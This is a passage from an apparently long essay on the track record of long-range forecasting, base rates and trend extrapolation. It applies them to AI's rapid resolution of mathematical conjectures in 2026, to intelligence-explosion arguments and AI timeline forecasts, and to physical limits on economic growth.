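where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation a 90 percent chance and 45 of them arrived, their average score was 0.45. Somebody who knew nothing about technology and answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

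On that measure, Kahn and Wiener did worse than someone who gave every item a 50 percent chance. Their mistake was overconfidence, since the same list would have been respectable with those odds. It is harder to judge whether 45 correct answers were impressive for 1967, because nobody polled other informed people at the time. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of innovations "very likely" by a certain date is hard to read as anything but a prediction.

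### Do trends beat expert opinion?

Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. The resulting paper, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), covers 769 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Researchers were able to check 435 of them and included 423 in the statistics. They counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the predicted wait. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

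The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 49% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | – | 21% |

Experts' forecasts succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for guessing. Mullins still concludes that every method beats guessing, based on a statistical test that assumed each method was at least as good as guessing unless the data refuted it. The experts' results did not refute it, but a sample of 58 is too small to refute much, so one can conclude only that the experts and the guesses were about equally good. Numerical trends did better than guessing, with 38 successes in 78 tries, when guessing would have produced about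 16.

This comparison is weak evidence for ignoring experts, because the two sets of forecasts differ in subject as well as method. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one document, the 1964 RAND report, which dealt largely with inventions. Many of the trend forecasts come from United Nations projections of urban and rural populations, which change slowly.

Mullins also found that success hardly depended on how far ahead people looked. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 percent of the time, and those of more than twenty years 37 percent. Much of this similarity comes from the scoring rule, which allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error. The event must fall within a window of about six years for a ten-year forecast and eighteen years for a thirty-year one. Mullins's random guesses, spread over 59 years, would hit the first window about 12 percent of the time and the second about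 32 percent. The ten-year forecasts therefore did very well compared with guessing, but the longest ones may have done little better.

Mullins also found that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. But the error could be measured only for events that had happened, fewer than 240 of the 423. Many of the others are things that forecasters expected by some date but that still do not exist. Those forecasts were too early, and the average leaves them out.

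Open Philanthropy published the study with a warning against drawing major conclusions from it. The analysis treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen, which produces some odd results. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women employed in 1990 at 55.2 percent. The actual figure was close, at 58.5 percent, but the forecast counts as a failure because employment had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Another forecast, that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, was correct but has no arrival date to score.

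### Three novelists and a list of futurists

Forecasts of population and employment are very different from forecasts of Dyson swarms. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted predictions more like forecasts of advanced AI, made by people who had not become famous for predicting correctly. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and hired the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and ignored the novels. Karnofsky then counted only predictions about events at least 30 years away.

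| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the unclear cases | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Among the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. His engineering study of communications satellites was more careful.

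In "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine", Karnofsky judges Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, though he admits that there is no agreed standard for a good record. He takes the same view of Kahn and Wiener, that forecasters often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right but sound too certain. Since the novelists were mostly guessing casually, he expects today's more careful forecasts of AI to do better.

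A blogger who scored the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists found much lower accuracy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku about 3 percent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon about 10 percent. Others were too vague to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 percent, which includes predictions they considered "essentially correct".

Part of the disagreement is about how to score predictions. Karnofsky leaves near misses out of his percentages, while the blogger counts them as misses. The blogger also gives no credit for statements that could hardly have turned out false. In one passage that Arb marked as right, the writer says only that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be put to full use. Another is a string of questions about computers in sport. Most of the novelists' predictions had no date, so Arb usually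 filled in an average one for the writer, whereas many of Kurzweil's named a year and could be wrong if they came true later.

The two critics even read the same data differently. Volunteers had rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up the results in 2020, added up all the votes. Karnofsky relied on those totals, in which 52 percent of votes were flatly "false" and unfavourable votes outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. The blogger averaged the votes for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 came out as "true". Kurzweil did badly by both methods, but averaging seems the better choice because volunteers chose which predictions to rate, and a raw total gives extra weight to those that more people rated.

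The way the predictions were marked cannot explain the whole gap, however. The novelists still score between 28 and 40 percent when every unclear case is counted against them, and the blogger agrees that they did much better than the futurists. The choice of people to compare probably explains much of the rest. Novelists become famous by writing good stories, while futurists may well become famous by making startling predictions, which are usually wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, when American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year. The predictions he got right were mostly modest, such as the wide use of hearing implants.

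### How selection makes a record

Fame also distorts the record of successful forecasts. If 1,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, on average about one of them will get all ten right, and a historian who looks only at that person will mistake luck for skill. The blogger's examples of good forecasters have the same weakness because they came from memory. One was a software engineer who made nine predictions, mostly about his own industry over five to ten years, and got about half of them right. The blogger thinks such people succeed because they know their subject in detail. That may be true, but a sample of remembered successes is weak evidence for it.

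Lists of famous blunders have the opposite fault. Nobody collects quotations from people who said in 1960 that cars would still have wheels.

Forecasters can also improve their score by choosing what to forecast. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 public bets in one count of his record, largely by betting against extreme claims. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after that deadline, on 31 January 2020. Caplan's record is strong evidence that extreme claims about the next decade or so tend to fail. But a forecaster who only bets against such claims will never predict a large change until it is nearly certain, so this method can't describe a radical future.

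### Bombs and borders

The best test of long-range judgment comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began asking experts for probabilities in the 1980s. The figures in his 2005 book, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, show that their accuracy declined gradually over longer horizons, though he has often said that it fell toward chance about five years out. For questions one or two years ahead, experts' probabilities differed from what happened by about 15 percentage points, and for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead, by about 16. The share of the variation in outcomes that they could predict was already low for the shorter questions, at about 16 percent, and fell to about 13 percent for the longer ones.

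Tetlock had also asked small groups some 25-year questions in 1988 and 1997, all of which could be answered by 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four experts on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

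The researchers wanted questions of medium difficulty, so they avoided hopeless ones, such as who would be president in 25 years, and ones that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. They compared the answers with the **base rate**, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. The scores below are Brier scores averaged over the three periods.

| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the overall base rate |
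|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Both groups beat the base rate, which was a hard benchmark because it was the rate that actually occurred, and nobody could have known it in 1988. The nuclear experts cut the error by more than half. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that they also did best at every probability threshold, so a government would have done better to listen to them whatever probability it treated as alarming. The border experts were no more accurate than anyone else.

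There is some evidence that events more than five years away can be forecast, but it is thin. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their samples were small, that the answers were hurried, and that a scale in steps of 10 percent suited rare events so badly that 65 percent of all answers were zero. The 25-year nuclear result depends on three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

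Error also grew as forecasts extended further ahead, about two and a half times faster for forecasts about borders than for those about nuclear weapons. Some of this growth is automatic, because more things change in 25 years than in five, and a forecaster can no longer score well by predicting no change.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) used six statistical models to forecast ten economic variables from many countries, 10 and 25 years ahead. Simple models were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as the models implied. For variables that drift without returning to an average, the model that performed well was a random walk, in which each year's value is last year's plus an unpredictable change.

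In a random-walk model, the range of likely outcomes widens with the square root of time. The range at 25 years is five times as wide as at one year, and at a million years it would be a thousand times as wide, so the model can be perfectly calibrated and still rule out almost nothing.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Kurzweil and Heinlein expected too much change, but people who have forecast AI in the 2020s have mostly expected too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to set up, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments, estimated the chance of catastrophes up to 2100. They also answered questions about the next few years, and the institute has scored the first of those. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress.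 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent.

The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached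 94 percent by September.

These forecasts cover a few years at most, so they provide little direct evidence about long-range accuracy. They do show that discounting every prediction of dramatic change, which the futurists' scores might seem to justify, would have worked badly in these cases.

### Does accuracy over twenty years carry over to a million?

Nearly all the forecasts in these studies cover between one year and a few decades, and concern things that already had names, such as countries, populations and telephones. Even over that time, Mullins's researchers had trouble with forecasts about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed when the forecasts came due. A forecast about "nations" or "wages" in the year one million may likewise fail because it has no clear subject. Physical quantities such as power and temperature should remain meaningful for longer.

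The record also does not test how well forecasters handle new physics. If Carroll is right that engineers have put no discovery in fundamental physics to use since 1947, every forecast scored here was made and judged while the known laws were enough. A mistake like Thomson's about the Sun could not have shown up in that period, so good scores since 1964 are no evidence that forecasters can cope with such a discovery.

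A more basic difficulty is the lack of timely feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and can adjust. In 1997 Tetlock asked about the chance of nuclear war within a hundred years, a question that may not be settled until 2097. Nobody who makes forecasts about the year one million will learn whether they were right, and neither will anyone who might reward or correct them. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the distant forecasts from one tournament read more like "opinion polls" than predictions. Organisers can pay people for correctly guessing what other good forecasters will say. This encourages care, but the whole group can agree and still be wrong.

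One might hope to use near forecasts as a substitute, by trusting the distant forecasts of whoever did best over twenty years. Arithmetic limits how far this can go. If an event has the same probability *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues use this formula to show that a 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war would amount to a 63 percent risk over a century. Now suppose two forecasters estimate the annual chance of an event that would end a civilisation's expansion, one at one in 100,000 and the other at one in ten million.

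| Annual chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0002% | 9.5% |

Over twenty years, both forecasters say the event will almost certainly not happen, and both will almost certainly be right, so their scores will be nearly identical. Over a million years, only one of them expects the event. Even if the higher probability estimate is correct, somebody would have to watch about 5,000 civilisations for twenty years each to expect to see the event once.

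A good record over twenty years still suggests that a person does not exaggerate, handles probabilities sensibly and knows when to fall back on a base rate. Somebody who lacks those habits is unlikely to do better at longer range, so a bad record is a reason to distrust a forecaster about the year one million, though a good one is only a weak reason for trust. The tournament's organisers found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so the scores did not settle the disagreement about that risk.

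Some forecasts about the very distant future can be checked without waiting for the outcome. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, and they can test the theory behind this forecast now by observing stars at different stages of life, including red giants that were once much like the Sun. To test in the same way a forecast of what people will choose to do in a million years, we would need to observe older civilisations, and astronomers have not found any.

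## How far do base rates and trends reach when progress speeds up?

Astronomers have found no older civilisations to learn from, so forecasters extrapolate from our own past. They can count how often an event has happened, measure how long something has lasted, or extend a trend. Each method assumes that whatever shaped the past will keep working the same way. In 2026 that assumption failed in mathematics, where results are unusually easy to date and count.

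The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a dinner in California on 19 November 2026. A guest asked him how much longer it would take an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and suggested several more years. Aaronson advised against being sure, and woke up the next morning to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's models to prove the hypothesis.

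### Counting comparable cases

Suppose the guest had wanted a probability for the next year, going only by the past. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* comparable trials, the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, puts the chance that it will happen in the next trial at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the trials begin, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, each value has a weight proportional to *p*^*s* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*), and the weighted average of *p* is given by the formula above. With no trials, the estimate is one half. The estimate is never exactly 0 or 1, so a forecaster can use the rule for things that have not happened yet.

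Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule is for people who know only the count, and Laplace added that anyone who understood why the Sun rises should be far more confident.

They still have to decide what to count. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven "Millennium" problems, one of which was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by 2003. In September 2026 OpenAI set its AI agents on the other six, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they resolved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The dinner guest could have used any of these comparison classes:

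| Comparison class on 19 November 2026 | Successes | Trials | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since Riemann posed the problem | 0 | 167 | 0.6% |
| Years that each Millennium problem had stood open since 2000 | 2 | about 159 | 1.9% |
| Problems OpenAI attempted in September | 1 | 6 | 25% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the answers differ by a factor of about forty, and Laplace's rule gives no way to choose between them. The bottom row looks best in hindsight, but it rests on only six cases. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the five failures, since The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) lists it among the problems OpenAI's agents had tried.

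### Asking how long something has lasted

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a method for estimating how much longer something will last from its age alone, without comparable cases. It assumes that we observe the thing at a random moment in its life, so the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. There is therefore a 50 percent chance that this fraction is between a quarter and three-quarters. The time remaining is three times the present age if a quarter has passed, and a third of the present age if three-quarters have passed, so there is a 50 percent chance that the time remaining is between those two values. For 95 percent confidence, the range is 1/39 to 39 times the present age.

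Gott had tried this on the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. His argument gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. In general, something of age *T* lasts at least another *t* years with probability

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

For the Riemann hypothesis, which is 167 years old, this gives a 0.6 percent chance of a proof within a year. Laplace's rule gives the same figure because its formula is nearly the same. After *n* trials with no successes, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* trials will also have none.

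Applying Gott's argument to civilisation raises the problem of comparison classes again. Our species is about 300,000 years old, which gives it a 23 percent chance of lasting another million years. Industrial society is about 250 years old, which gives it a chance of about one in 4,000. A forecaster asking whether anyone will be around to build a Dyson swarm in the year one million has to decide which age to use.

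The argument also requires the question to be asked at a random moment, but people rarely ask about the future at random. Gott warned against using the argument at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests have come to see it begin. Aaronson's dinner companion asked about the Riemann hypothesis because AI had been solving famous problems all year. For similar reasons, most people who speculate about the next million years live in a time of unusually fast technological change.

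The physicist Carlton Caves had a simpler objection, that the argument ignores everything else people know. He offered to bet Gott that certain elderly dogs would not live to twice their present age, though Gott's formula gives each dog an even chance of doing so.

### Extending a trend

Trends draw on more information than a count or an age. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies, such as solar panels and computer memory, whose costs had fallen by a roughly steady percentage each year. They modelled the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a drift, which means that each year it falls by a fixed amount and also receives a random shock of typical size *K*. The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from *m* years of data. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast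 *τ* years ahead is about

*K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term arises because shocks accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. Over short horizons, the forecast error grows with the square root of time, as in a random walk. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the error grows in proportion to time.

Take a solar panel whose cost has fallen by 10 percent a year for 30 years, with yearly shocks of about 15 percent.

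| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | a factor of 1.7 |
| 30 | 4% | a factor of 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.003% | a factor of 23 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴⁴ percent | a factor of a trillion |

Farmer and Lafond tested their model by forecasting from the early part of each record and comparing the results with the later part, up to twenty years ahead. The model described the forecast errors well. But the lower rows of the table are absurd: a $100 panel would cost about a quarter of a cent in a century, less than the glass in it. The error column does not capture this problem because the formula assumes that the average rate of change stays the same, and measures only how far costs may stray from that trend.

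### A half-life of 117 years

Settling mathematical conjectures also seemed to be a steady process. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and settled. Averaging the waiting times of the settled ones would have left out the conjectures still open, which tend to be the slow ones. The group instead used a standard method from medical statistics, which takes the conjectures still open at each age and calculates what share were then settled. A conjecture that is still open after 50 years counts towards the first 50 years and then drops out.

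The share still open after *t* years closely followed

2^(−*t*/117)

so a conjecture had a half-life of 117 years, or a 0.6 percent chance of falling in any given year. Unlike in Gott's argument, its age made no difference. Bergal warns that remembered conjectures may not be typical. People may forget old ones that nobody solved, and a conjecture may become famous because it is hard.

A small prediction market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, covered the 129 open problems on a Wikipedia list from August 2025. At the old rate, mathematicians would settle about three of them every four years. At one point traders gave a 13 percent chance that an AI would settle at least one before 2027.

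The following are among the problems that AI resolved in 2026.

| Problem | Posed | Resolved | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the same distance can occur among points in a plane (Erdős's conjecture was false) | 1946 | May | 80 |
| Whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 2000, as a prize problem | September | 26 |
| Unique Games Conjecture, on how hard it is to find approximate solutions | 2002 | October | 24 |
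| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers | 2009 | November | 17 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | 167 |

The Algorithmic Bridge describes the Erdős result as the start of the run. By October, AI was solving problems in batches. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released the Unique Games proof and 371 other results in one day. A month later, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he wrote that he could no longer keep up by writing a post on each result.

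The Millennium problems are a fairer test of the old rate than a list of successes drawn up afterwards, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. If each of the six open problems had a 0.6 percent chance of being solved per year, the probability that at least two would be solved in the same year was about one in 1,900. Even the people running the attempt were surprised. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, in The Pioneer's report.

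Solving two out of six problems in a year would mean a half-life of 1.7 years if that rate continued. The old half-life is no longer a reliable guide, but the new one is also unreliable because it comes from only two cases and the easiest problems were probably solved first.

The meaning of "solved" has shifted as well. Alpöge's proof runs to some 17 million lines of computer code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. The theorem is proved, but in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute still looks forward to a "rigorous human understanding" of it. In nearly all of Bergal's cases, the proof and the understanding arrived at the same time, so nobody had to specify which one a forecast was about.

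### Machines that design machines

AI may come to speed up its own development as well as mathematics. The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in the 1960s, in a passage quoted in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022). Good imagined a machine that is far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

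Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once minds greater than ours exist, people will have to discard their old models of the world, and that nobody can foresee what comes after. He thought science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". He still estimated when we would reach that wall, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

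Vinge was surely right that we can't predict the particular ideas of a mind far cleverer than ours, and Popper had argued much the same about future knowledge in general. But we can still predict some outcomes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a weak chess player can't predict a world champion's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, we can predict that a Dyson swarm would glow in the infrared even if a superintelligence designed it.

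*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more measured version, arguing that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. If AI and human research effort were equal at some point, the total would be 13 times larger a year later.

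Forethought compresses the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what a century in a decade would be like. In this timeline, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Since people would not think any faster, Forethought also suggests imagining the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

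### Does the horizon depend on years or on change?

If progress does speed up like this, a forecaster's range in years ought to shrink. One proposal is that predictability depends on how much the world changes between now and the date in question, and that the number of years matters only because change takes time. World output serves as a rough measure of change. If it grows at a rate *g*, and forecasts become useless after some amount of change *A*, then the horizon is

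*H* = *A* / *g*

Suppose forecasters can say something useful about the next thirty years when output grows by 3 percent a year. Output multiplies by about 2.4 over that period. If change runs ten times as fast, output grows by the same factor in three years, and the forecasters' horizon shrinks from thirty years to three.

A future speed-up shortens today's forecasting horizon too. Suppose that change continues at the old pace for two more years and then becomes ten times faster. After those two years, 28 years of the thirty-year allowance remain, but at the faster pace they last only 2.8 years. Today's horizon is therefore 4.8 years.

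I find nothing in the record that tests this formula directly, and history offers awkward cases.

 

Nobody in 1340 foresaw that the Black Death would kill a third or more of Europe's population within about a dozen years. Yet the European economy was barely growing, which by this measure should have made the next few decades easy to forecast. Some dangers also come at a fixed rate per year, so a decade with a century's worth of progress would still bring only ten years' worth of asteroid risk.

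The proposal works better if each subject has its own horizon. Forethought expects the largest speed-up where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and a smaller one where they must wait for slow or expensive experiments, as in particle physics and drug development. The events of 2026 fit that pattern. A January forecast about open conjectures was out of date by December, while eclipse forecasts remained accurate.

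If we measure forecasting horizons by the amount of change rather than by years, they could also lengthen again when change slows. In *The End of Possibility*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that growth and innovation must eventually slow to a crawl, and that for trillions of years afterwards the possibilities "will be known and fixed". If so, most of the distant future will be far more stable than the next century, and somebody living then could forecast the following million years with some confidence. To forecast that era from today, we would first have to forecast the period of rapid change, because it determines which stable state people end up in.

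### Thorstad's objections

All of this depends on progress actually speeding up. The philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come to match human intelligence, but he denies that its intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to far exceed ours.

Ordinary exponential growth is slower than it sounds. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

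Thorstad's cautionary example is a model of world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960. It amounts to dividing roughly 180 billion by the number of years left until November 2026. That gives 2.7 billion people for 1960 and 6.4 billion for 1999, both within about 10% of the actual figures. For 2016 it gives more than 16 billion, but the actual population was about 7.5 billion. For Friday 13 November 2026 it gives an infinite population, but the actual population that day was a little over eight billion. The model worked for nearly forty years, then failed because people started having fewer children.

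Thorstad thinks claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, and he gives reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by adding more money and people, as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

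Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If every doubling also allowed companies to run twice as many AI researchers, the supply of research would grow faster than the amount needed for each doubling. This may not hold for AI as a whole, since chips are only one ingredient and later doublings may be harder.

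Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle. If a share *b* of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most 1/*b* times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. Thorstad applies this limit to algorithms, but it applies equally to research. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so at most a tenth of the work can stay at the old pace. If a fifth of the work is experiments, clinical trials and construction that can't be sped up, the century of progress takes at least twenty years, and the thirty-year horizon shrinks to six years instead of three.

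Thorstad also points to limits on physical resources. Forethought partly agrees, and expects electricity and other constraints to limit the computing power used to train the largest models within a decade. They disagree about whether the slowdown will come before or after AI has transformed research.

### Two sets of dates

Forecasters who work on this question full-time disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than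 top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

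These are different milestones, and a company could automate its own research long before AI outperformed professionals in every office occupation. That difference probably explains only part of the gap, because AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would nearly meet the panel's definition, and Lifland and colleagues think such AI may well exist before 2028. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, largely because of AI itself. METR's estimate was the evidence that most influenced the AI Futures Project.

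The project's own forecasts show how quickly such dates can move. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* appeared, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had hardly changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident".

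Three months later they inferred from METR's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that. METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate overall, so the surprise may turn out smaller than it looked. Still, such a bad miss after three months could mean either that AI progress can now be forecast only a very short time ahead or that the model was poor. A single miss is not enough to tell which.

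Most of the project's new dates come from extending recent trends, some only months old. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a short record makes *m* small and the error in the estimated trend large. This error matters less for a date one year away than for one in 2050, but it leaves little basis for forecasting what happens after the milestone.

### Growth that has to stop

Sometimes physics can show that a trend must end. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be

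1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get far beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

The result hardly depends on getting the resources right. The time that growth at a rate *g* takes to multiply output by *R* is

*t* = ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*)

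and a logarithm changes slowly. If physicists discovered resources a million times greater than everything in the galaxy, growth at 2 percent would use them up only 700 years later. A mistake as large as Thomson's about the Sun's age would move the date by only about three centuries.

More territory would not help for long either. The volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing can travel faster than light. After 8,200 years of expansion at the speed of light, it would be growing by less than 0.04 percent a year. This argument relies on relativity, since faster-than-light travel would remove the limit.

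A fair reply is that economic growth is growth in value, and people may find ways to make life better without using more matter. Physics sets no limit on how much somebody might value a poem, for example. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that several world economies per atom is imaginable, but only with a transformation of life far beyond anything in human history. Such a world would no longer continue the present trend.

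The argument is tighter for energy, which can be measured in joules. The physics blog Do the Math assumes that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, in 275 years people would need all the power that solar panels with 20 percent efficiency could supply if they covered the Earth's land. They would need the Sun's whole output in about 1,400 years, and that of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500.

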